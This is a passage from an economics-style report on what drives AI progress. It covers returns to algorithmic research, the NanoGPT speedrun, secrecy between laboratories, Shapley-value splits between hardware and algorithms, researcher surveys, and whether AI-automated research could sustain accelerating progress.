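The ranges cover 90 percent of the probability, except those for chess and Tadepalli's estimate, which cover 95 percent. Tadepalli also lists a 2025 estimate for computer vision of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden at Forethought. Most of the ranges include 1, the value at which AI systems that had taken over the research could sustain exponential progress by themselves.

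The highest figure, for logic solvers, is one of the least well supported. These programs check whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Erdil and colleagues inferred their rate of progress from a remark in another paper that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They assumed that hardware efficiency doubled every two years and that the algorithms improved at the same rate. Tadepalli's estimate has a different weakness, since his staff figures start in late 2022 and his main efficiency figures only in April 2024.

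For language models, the estimated returns depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising. Most of these calculations assume a threefold gain each year, while Anson Ho's best guess in his review for Epoch AI is tenfold. Using his figure would roughly double the returns, because the formula uses logarithms and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. This is less than the several-fold increase Ho expects. The estimate based on OpenAI's growth would rise from 0.96 to 2.0, and the one based on papers from 1.89 to about 4. These higher estimates hold only if efficiency was rising tenfold a year while research effort grew at the rates above. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently. If so, the formula does not apply, because it assumes steady growth.

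Scale-dependent innovations, by contrast, lower the estimate, because part of the measured gain comes from larger training runs rather than research. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues' results as gains of 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale. Dividing by the same growth in research effort gives returns of 0.80 and 0.35. These figures are rough because the gains and the effort come from different years, but they suggest the correction could be as large as the one for faster progress.

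The estimate depends just as much on which researchers are counted. If OpenAI's staff are the only input, a threefold yearly gain implies returns of 1.3. If the input is all AI authors, whose number has grown by at least 23 percent a year, the same gain implies returns of up to about 5. Counting only laboratory staff probably underestimates the returns, because language models draw on outside research, while counting everyone who publishes on AI probably overestimates them. The returns to language-model research could plausibly be anywhere from well below one to about four.

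### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows in more detail how results accumulate. Contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed error on web text, using eight H100s. The original model had 124 million parameters. Every record comes with its code, which the next contestant uses as a starting point. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

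| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the competition | 1.6× | 14% |

Most of the gain therefore came from results that already existed elsewhere. Many of the steps were also easy to carry out. In record 12, the contestant made training 30 percent faster by switching to a newly released attention library. The library is sophisticated, but using it took little more than moving the existing code over.

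The easy gains ran out quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025, after 21 records, training took less than three minutes. The first year thus brought a 15-fold speed-up, or about 14 percent per record. The next 56 records brought only a 2.1-fold speed-up, or 1.3 percent each. Contestants had invented the technique behind just one of the first 20 records, but they invented those behind a third of the later ones. They seem to have used up the published techniques that suited the task and then had to find their own.

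After that early phase, further progress has not obviously become harder. METR (2026) returned to the speedrun in July to compare people with AI agents, and found that both the gain and the human effort per record had been roughly steady since January 2025. A 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR calls this stability somewhat surprising. If every 1 percent always took the same effort, β would be zero. But the evidence is thin, because the effort figures come from interviews with two prolific contributors and from a language model's guesses, and the public record omits failed attempts. Contestants could also draw on a growing body of outside research, so constant effort within the competition is compatible with a positive β for the field as a whole.

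Speedrun results have also helped train much larger models. The third record introduced the Muon optimizer, which Chinese developers later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other speedrun methods may not work at frontier scale.

Building on earlier code also means inheriting its mistakes. For months, contestants worked from a program in which one setting had no effect, until an AI system called Station noticed the error. Station is one of four AI systems that share credit with people for records up to March 2026. Another, which *Aster* (2026) describes, cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making better use of the chips' memory. *Aster* puts this gain at 1.6 percent and those of two earlier AI systems at 0.9 and 1.3 percent, so all three were close to the average gain for a record in that period.

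### Using a published result

A result is only useful to someone who can put it into practice. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking AI agents to repeat 19 of the first 20 steps in the speedrun. They left out one step because it consisted only of a software upgrade. For each step, an agent received the code of the previous record and, in most versions of the test, a hint about the next one. The hint could be pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

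(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent that reached nine minutes would score 0.5.

The agents ran on models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and struggled to match the human records even with detailed hints. Knowing what an improvement consisted of was therefore not enough for them to reproduce it. Those models are now long out of date, so the finding is little evidence of what current models can do.

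By mid-2026, agents could improve slightly on the existing record. METR started six agents from record 78 and let each spend heavily on experiments. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their code, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated the budget at which each agent would make as much progress as a human, with results ranging from zero to about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1 percent improvement, the top of that range corresponds to a 1.2 percent improvement.

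METR explains this pattern by comparing it to apple picking. An agent can reach only some of the apples, so it picks those easily and then stalls, while people can still reach others. If this comparison holds, an agent will find fewer improvements when it starts from code another agent has already improved, but earlier human work does not put it at a similar disadvantage relative to people. How many easy discoveries remain in a field therefore depends partly on who is searching, and a new kind of researcher or a new tool can make progress easy again for a while.

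### How results spread between laboratories

The model treats results as a single stock that every researcher can use. In practice, each laboratory has its own unpublished methods and whatever it can learn from others. Publication is the most complete way to share a result, especially when it includes the code. People who change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, carry knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which promising ideas failed.

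Developers can also release a model's weights, which lets others run it, study it and train it further without repeating the original training. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025. This short lag suggests that new capabilities spread quickly, but it does not show how. A developer who catches up may have copied a method, learned from a rival's model or made the same discovery independently.

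Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, lets a developer benefit from a rival's progress without learning the rival's methods. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so the full gain in efficiency was smaller than the 33-fold gain that figure implies. Distillation therefore helps followers more than the leading developer, who has no better model to learn from.

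### What secrecy would change

If laboratories publish less, each has to build more on its own work. How much this slows progress depends on how far their discoveries overlap. Suppose two laboratories each find ten improvements, each raising efficiency by 10 percent, and the gains multiply.

| Improvements both laboratories find | Efficiency if they share | Efficiency if they keep them secret |
|---|---|---|
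| None | 6.7× | 2.6× |
| Five | 4.2× | 2.6× |
| All ten | 2.6× | 2.6× |

Secrecy slows progress most when laboratories explore different ideas. When they find the same ones, sharing finished results doesn't help, but sharing plans earlier could have avoided half the work. Secrecy therefore increases the duplication penalty across the field, even if each laboratory organizes its own researchers well.

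Small outside projects would lose the most if laboratories stopped sharing their techniques. More than half of the speedrun's gain came from techniques that contestants copied directly from papers and libraries, and contestants in a later competition could not copy techniques that were kept secret. The laboratories would lose too, since outsiders with less to build on would be less likely to produce another technique like Muon.

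Secrecy can't block every way that results spread. Employees change jobs, and customers who buy access to a model can collect its answers, which rivals can use to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Capabilities may therefore keep spreading after the methods behind them stop spreading. Followers could then match a leading model without being able to improve on it as its developer can.

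Returns to research would also become harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues already describe compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain, and without such estimates nobody outside the laboratories can accurately measure how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. The right measure of research effort would change too, because a laboratory that learned little from others would depend on its own staff and chips, which have grown much faster than the field as a whole. If its algorithmic efficiency rose no faster than before, its returns to research would be closer to the low estimates based on OpenAI than to the high ones based on all AI authors.

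## How much of past progress each factor explains

A factor can grow quickly without causing much of AI's improvement. Researchers have estimated each factor's contribution by running old programs on new computers, fitting statistical models to past results and surveying AI researchers. Most of these studies divide the credit between computing power and algorithms. Their estimates of algorithms' share range from almost none to slightly more than half, partly because there is no single correct way to divide credit between factors that help each other.

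### Dividing credit when factors interact

Suppose a new computer alone makes it possible to solve 10 more problems within a time limit, a new program alone makes it possible to solve 30 more, and both together make it possible to solve 100 more. The separate gains add up to only 40. The other 60 problems require both improvements, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

The credit each factor gets then depends on which comes first. If the owner buys the computer first, it adds 10 problems and the program adds 90. If the owner installs the program first, it adds 30 and the computer adds 70. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives hardware (10 + 70)/2 = 40 problems and software (90 + 30)/2 = 60. Each factor gets the gain it produces alone plus half of the 60 problems that need both.

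The method comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the members. The amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors can be updated in 120 different orders, and averaging over those orders requires a result for each of the 32 combinations of old and new factors.

A Shapley value also doesn't measure how much progress would be lost without a factor. In the example, hardware gets credit for 40 problems, but someone running the new program on the old computer would solve 70 fewer problems than on the new one.

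The same difficulty arises when factors multiply. If a new computer is 2 times as fast and a new program 50 times as fast, together they are 100 times as fast. The computer adds 1 unit of speed if it comes first and 50 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 25.5 of the 99 units gained, or 26 percent. If the gains are measured in logarithms, the order makes no difference and the computer's share is only 15 percent. The 26 percent is a share of the extra work done per day, while the 15 percent is a share of the number of doublings. Comparing two published splits therefore requires checking which quantity each one divides.

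### Old and new programs on old and new computers

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that run both old and new programs on both old and new computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this with the logic-checking programs known as SAT solvers. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a computer bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

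The old solvers on the new computer solved 240 problems in total, and the new solvers on the old computer solved 281. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The table shows the Shapley method applied to their counts, first for all six solvers and then for other choices from the same data.

| Solvers compared | Both old | New computer only | New solver only | Both new | Hardware's share | Software's share |
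|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three old and three new, total | 158 | 240 | 281 | 573 | 45% | 55% |
| Problems that at least one of the three solved | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 50% | 50% |
| Grasp (1996) and MapleSat19 (2019) | 73 | 76 | 77 | 195 | 50% | 50% |
| SATO (2000) and CaDiCaL (2019) | 15 | 19 | 98 | 190 | 27% | 73% |

In the first row, about half of the total gain appeared only when new solvers ran on the new computer. For Grasp and MapleSat19, the share was 94 percent. MapleSat19 won a 2019 competition, but on the old computer it solved only four more problems than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines. When so much of the gain is joint, an even split mostly reflects the Shapley rule, which divides joint gains equally.

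The last row shows how much the starting point matters. SATO belongs to an older family of solvers that did not learn from dead ends the way their successors do. Starting the comparison from SATO counts the invention of that kind of learning as software progress, which raises software's share to 73 percent.

The experiment probably understates the contribution of hardware. To keep the comparison fair, Fichte and colleagues limited each run to 512 megabytes of memory and used only solvers that run on a single processor, so the new computer could not use all its advantages. The new solvers also came close to the maximum score on the new computer, so the experiment did not measure all of the combined gain from new solvers and hardware.

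Linear programming offers a longer record. It finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the beginning and end of that period. They found that computers had become about 20 times as fast, and that better algorithms brought a further 9-fold speed-up for linear problems and 50-fold for mixed-integer ones. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42 percent of the gain for linear problems and 57 percent for mixed-integer ones.

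These averages hide large differences between problems. They also understate algorithmic progress, because the old solvers could not solve many problems that take seconds today. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports in its review of earlier work that 62 percent of the problems on one recent benchmark once took more than a day and now take 104 seconds on average.

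The estimate here also depends on the period chosen. A 50-fold gain over 19 years means that algorithms doubled in speed about every 40 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, based on running 1,892 mixed-integer problems through successive releases of two commercial solvers on fixed hardware. Progress was probably faster in the earlier years. In a 2012 review of the field, Robert Bixby found that linear solvers alone became more than 1,000 times as fast between 1988 and 1995.

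A much larger figure comes from *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that cites a 780,000-fold speed-up from software between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold speed-up from hardware since 1993. Together these multiply to about 450 billion, split almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. But the total combines two separate estimates, and nobody obtained it by running a 1991 solver on a 2015 computer. The hardware figure implies growth of 83 percent a year, compared with about 17 percent in Koch and colleagues' comparison. It probably includes machines with many more processors, which a solver may not be able to use fully.

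*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites two experiments that pair chess programs with hardware from a different period. The first found that a modern program would have played at world-champion level on a 1994 personal computer. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. The second found that old programs became much stronger on modern hardware. Software and hardware improvements therefore both produced large gains, but these results do not show how the two gains compare in size.

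### How well computing power predicts performance

Old software is often lost or no longer runs, so many studies rely on historical records instead. Katja Grace's 2013 report subtracted the probable contribution of hardware from total progress in six areas of computing, and attributed between a third and a half of the progress to algorithms.

Thompson and colleagues used regression and came to a different conclusion. For each of five fields, they fitted a line relating past performance to the logarithm of computing power, then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

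| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 per forecast length | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

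They interpret these percentages as contributions and conclude that computing power, together with the algorithmic changes needed to use it, accounts for half or more of the improvement. But the share of variation a factor explains can differ from the share of the gain it caused. Suppose that computing power and algorithms both improve at a steady rate and contribute equally. Performance then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, so computing power alone explains all of the variation in the regression, even though algorithms caused half of the gain.

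The chess data suggest that this happened to some extent. Computing power grew by 0.14 a year in base-10 logarithms, so at 242 points per tenfold increase it would account for 34 of the 37.6 points programs gained each year, or 90 percent. Before the match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue's engineers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed was worth 200 points on their machine. At that rate, computing power would account for 74 percent. Grace put computing power's share at roughly half. The chess study also measured computing power in positions examined per second, which depends on how the program is written as well as on the computer.

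Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation with evidence from practice. The US weather agency tests whether forecasts improve when a model runs for longer than it normally could, and uses the results to justify buying faster computers. Organizations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines. This is good evidence that computing power improves performance, but it does not show what share of past gains computing power caused.

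The figures for protein folding and oil are weaker still. The researchers reviewed about 200 protein-folding papers but found usable data on computing power for only five systems. Two of these were DeepMind's AlphaFold models, which had new designs as well as more computing power. For oil, the researchers first removed the long-term trend, because new wells become harder to find as companies exhaust the easy sites. The 85 percent therefore applies only to the variation that remained.

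However the credit is divided, performance in the study rose by only 0.02 to 0.11 percent for each one percent increase in computing power. Computing power could still account for most of the gains because it grew so much, by a factor of 390 million in the case of Go. A factor's share of past progress is its elasticity multiplied by its growth, so a factor with a weak effect can contribute more than a stronger one if it grew enough.

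### Image recognition and language models

For modern AI, researchers have replaced the crossing experiment with an equation. They fit it to many published models and use it to predict how untried combinations would perform. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits such an equation to about a hundred models that classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The equation predicts performance from compute, the amount of training data and the date. The paper then calculates Shapley values for the improvement from one well-known model to another.

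Epoch AI summarizes the result as roughly 45 percent of progress from compute, 45 percent from algorithms and 10 percent from data. Depending on which two models are compared, the share ranged from 25 to 70 percent for algorithms and from 30 to 55 percent for compute. Algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for the same performance about every nine months (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 25 months).

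The halving time was shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had found for the same task, though the interval includes both. Epoch AI points out that Hernandez and Brown's method holds performance fixed, so its estimates depend heavily on the level chosen. Newer algorithms seem to add little if the target is easy, because early methods can reach it with a little more compute. But early methods may need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain everything. Changing the target can change the estimated pace about tenfold.

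Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to language in 2024. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their starting point was the scaling law from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, in which a model's error falls as it gets more parameters and more training data. They augmented it with a steady improvement in how well models use each of the two:

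L = p / (N e^(nt))^u + q / (D e^(dt))^v

Here L is the error at predicting the next token, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a base year. The constants p, q, u and v describe how error falls with scale. The rates n and d describe algorithmic progress. If n is 0.5, for example, a model with a million parameters performs as well after one year as one with 1.65 million would have at the start.

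Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms increase effective compute at the rate n + d. The fitted rates add up to about 0.99 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months (ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.70 years), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

That interval doesn't include uncertainty about which equation to use. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and several predicted the data about equally well. When they pooled the ten best, the central estimate was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold. The data fit such different rates because later models had both better algorithms and more compute.

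The researchers divided the fall in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, among four improvements: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. They started from an early model, added the improvements in every possible order, and averaged the effect of each. The table combines the first two improvements as scaling and the last two as algorithms.

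| From | To | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues concluded that scaling had contributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains and algorithms 5 to 40 percent. Algorithms' share was lower in later comparisons. They found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, so the share probably fell because developers increased compute much faster from about 2018.

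The same study also contains a more even split. From 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved as much as if compute had grown 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth and algorithms for 42 percent. The Shapley calculation gives a different split partly because it compares particular models, and partly because it divides up improvements in perplexity instead of doublings of effective compute. The paper's figure of "up to 95 percent" for compute comes from a single year in which OpenAI made its models much larger.

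These splits depend on predictions for models that never existed, such as a network with 2012's methods and GPT-3's size. Nobody can check these predictions as directly as Fichte and colleagues could test an old solver on a new computer. The equation also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, which is doubtful for the Transformer. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, as in most such estimates, but excludes improvements made after pretraining.

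The data in the two studies end in 2022 and 2023, and more recent growth rates give algorithms a larger share. Anson Ho's best guess in his 2026 review is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms account for 59 percent of the growth in effective compute at his best guess, and for 30 to 71 percent across his range.

Faster chips explain a much smaller share of progress than compute as a whole does. Since 2018, the chips in the largest training runs have become about 1.4 times as fast each year. That accounts for 12 percent of the growth in effective compute if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and 9 percent if it grows tenfold. These percentages cover only the direct effect of faster chips on training, and leave out how faster chips helped people improve the algorithms.

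### Where researchers and earlier results disappear

None of these designs estimates a separate share for researchers or accumulated results. An experimenter can run an old program on a new computer, but nobody can repeat the past decade with half as many researchers, or with the same researchers and none of the papers they read. In the two-level model, people and earlier results affect capability only by raising algorithmic efficiency, so the share for algorithms includes their contribution and that of the computers used for experiments.

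The SAT experiment has the same limitation. Running a 2019 solver on a Pentium III removes the direct benefit of a modern computer, but the solver's developers had used modern computers to test their ideas. They had also built on a late-1990s method that the old solvers in the main comparison already used. The experiment doesn't measure either contribution separately.

Indirect effects could change the split greatly. By Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, about three quarters of the recent growth in research effort came from computing and one quarter from staff. If the same proportions held for the whole field from 2014 to 2023, and efficiency kept rising only because research effort did, three quarters of algorithms' 42 percent would go to computing, raising its total share from 58 to about 90 percent. Both assumptions are strong, and OpenAI is hardly typical of the field in earlier years.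 But the even splits in this literature are consistent with computing power having driven most of the progress, directly or indirectly.

Douglas and Verstyuk include researchers explicitly. They use a standard production function from economics:

Y = A K^0.2 L^0.8

Y is AI output, such as papers, patents or benchmark results. K is the stock of computing equipment, measured in FLOP/s, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A here is a productivity constant. The exponents are based on data from US organizations that provide research and development services, not on AI data. Employees receive about 80 percent of the value these organizations add, and in economic theory this share equals the elasticity of labour when markets are competitive.

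The formula explains why papers and patents grow much more slowly than computing power. Computing power doubles about every two years, and with an exponent of 0.2, it takes five doublings to double output. Growth in computing power alone therefore doubles output about every ten years, which matches the long-run trend. The number of researchers would have to double every eight years to contribute as much.

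Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law, in the broad sense of cheaper computing, has been the dominant driver of AI progress. They also call labour the most underappreciated input, because one percent more researchers raises output four times as much as one percent more computing. Both can be true because computing grew much faster than the number of researchers.

The model fits five decades of data fairly well with a single free constant, explaining 88 percent of the variation in papers and 66 percent in image classification. But benchmark performance has recently doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, several times as fast as the model predicts. One reason may be that Douglas and Verstyuk counted all US computing equipment and assumed that AI used a constant fraction of it. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022, so that fraction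 has probably risen a lot.

The exponent is also doubtful for frontier laboratories, where Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending. With an exponent of two thirds, output would double every three years if computing doubled every two. Papers and patents have grown far more slowly than that, but the benchmarks have improved at close to that pace. A single exponent may therefore not describe both academic research in general and the few companies that train the largest models.

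This model still doesn't account for earlier results separately. If they made researchers more productive over time, A would rise. Douglas and Verstyuk treat A as constant apart from random variation, but leave open the possibility that it grows.

### What AI researchers believe

Surveys can cover inputs that no experiment can remove. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with less of each of five inputs. The survey received 738 responses, a rate of 17 percent, though each person answered only some of the questions.

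| Change to the past | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

The answers add up to 220 percent, so they cannot be shares of credit. Removing part of one input also removes the gains it produces with the others. For the same reason, the owner in the first example would lose 70 problems without the new computer and 90 without the new program.

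The changes also differ in size, since computing is four times as expensive as it really became in the hardware question, while the input is only halved in the questions on funding and researchers. If progress has a constant elasticity with respect to the price of hardware, a 60 percent loss from a fourfold price increase implies a 37 percent loss from a twofold increase. That is almost the same as the loss from halving funding, which makes sense because both would roughly halve the computing a laboratory could buy. The answer on researchers implies an elasticity of about 0.42, near the top of the range from Forethought's interviews on how much extra labour would speed up AI research.

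The example answers included with each question may also have influenced the responses. In the AI Impacts questionnaire, the example for hardware was 75 percent for someone who thinks progress is proportional to computing per dollar, and the example for researchers was 50 percent for someone who thinks it is proportional to their number. The only example for the other three questions was 20 percent. Respondents often choose answers close to a number they have just read, which would raise the estimate for hardware.

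In 2023 AI Impacts asked a larger group the same five questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2,778 participants in the whole survey came from six publication venues instead of two. Hardware costs again had the largest estimated effect, and researcher effort again had one of the smallest. Algorithms, which had tied for second a year earlier, were now also among the smallest. Opinions on every input varied widely, and so many answers were exactly 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspect some people misunderstood the questions. They consider the fairly even results evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

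AI researchers, however, more often cite talent than compute as important to their own work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Specialized knowledge, talent or skills were rated very or extremely important to their most significant recent project by 90 percent, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute.

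Yet the same people put compute first when asked about the field as a whole. The table shows the percentage who strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade, or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
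| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

These answers are compatible. A typical project may need little compute and a very good researcher, while a few projects that use enormous amounts of compute set the records by which people judge the field. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, and 43 percent had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years. Those who already used the most compute were the most concerned about it.

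The budget question is also about how to spend the next dollar, while the question about the past covers everything that changed over ten years. Compute could have driven most of the gains because it grew so much, even if a university group with enough chips for its current experiments could gain more from another researcher. The survey is therefore weak evidence about frontier laboratories. Gelles and colleagues' findings on heavy users suggest that researchers there would be more likely to ask for chips.

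## AI systems as additional researchers

Until recently, a developer's research effort depended on how many people it hired and how many chips it bought. When AI systems do part of the research, effort also depends on how capable they are and how much inference compute the developer spends on running them. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Research effort, once an outside input to the two-level model, becomes part of a loop:

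R = R(L, E, I, C), with C = C(A × T)

Here L is the number of researchers, E is experiment compute, I is the inference compute used for research and C is capability. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Inference compute matters because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. The inference compute used for research has grown very fast. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

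### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying the elasticities along it:

p = (returns to research) × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A)

If p is greater than one, progress accelerates even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. If research effort rises with efficiency only through the loop, the equation for research makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^(β(p − 1)), where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When p is below one, the exponent is negative, so growth slows as efficiency rises. With β at one and p at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last, compared with twice as long without the loop. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the last.

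Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In this model, it follows only if each generation of machines improves research enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

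A loop with p below one can still speed up progress a great deal while other inputs are growing. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain p times as large, so the total is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) times the original gain. At p = 0.5, the loop eventually doubles the growth rate that increases in staff and experiment compute would sustain without it. Growth in training compute would raise capability further. AI could therefore double a developer's rate of progress without preventing a slowdown if the developer stopped buying chips and hiring people.

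### Fifteen percent per point

To estimate p, Cunningham and colleagues use their rough figure of one for the returns to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit increase in its natural logarithm. The loop then reaches the threshold if one more point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

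They estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. The calculation starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive, so the calculation assumes no gain at the start. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and (ln 4)/16 is 0.087, which corresponds to 9 percent per point.

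The arithmetic is right apart from a small mismatch in units, since the 15 percent is a logarithmic rate and the 9 percent is an ordinary one. The matching figures are 17 and 9 in ordinary percentages, or 0.154 and 0.087 in logarithms. Either way, p is about 0.56. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

The inputs matter far more than these details. The table shows the effect of replacing some of them with other estimates.

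| Assumptions | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| The same, with capability a quarter less responsive to compute | 10% | 9% | 0.90 |
| As published, but AI multiplies only labour, a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

The second row uses Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, and puts the loop above the threshold. But the estimate of 6.5 comes from fitting a line across different models, which overstates the effect of compute. The third row lowers that estimate by about a quarter, in line with Ho and colleagues' results for the Llama families, which brings p back below one. The last row applies the fourfold gain only to people's work and leaves experiment compute unchanged.

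The weakest input is the estimate of how research effort responds to capability, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But recent gains could also be larger than the average over all 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17 log points per index point, above the threshold.

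They also suggest estimating this response by multiplying inference's share of research spending by a trade-off, which is how many extra copies of a weaker model a more capable one is worth. Estimates from a 2023 report on much weaker models put the trade-off at 0.15 to 0.3 in the same units. For the response to reach 0.15, inference would have to account for at least half of all research spending. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share.

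The loop could also exceed the threshold for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a training run's compute is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half its original compute, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so its ability to optimize algorithms could improve much faster than its usefulness in the wider economy.

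### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli separates two kinds of AI improvement that a single measure would combine. Capability, in his terms, is the range of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how well it does those tasks and how much work it does on them per unit of inference compute. The table shows research output relative to that of the human staff alone. It applies his formula with his central assumption about how far more work on one task can make up for less on another.

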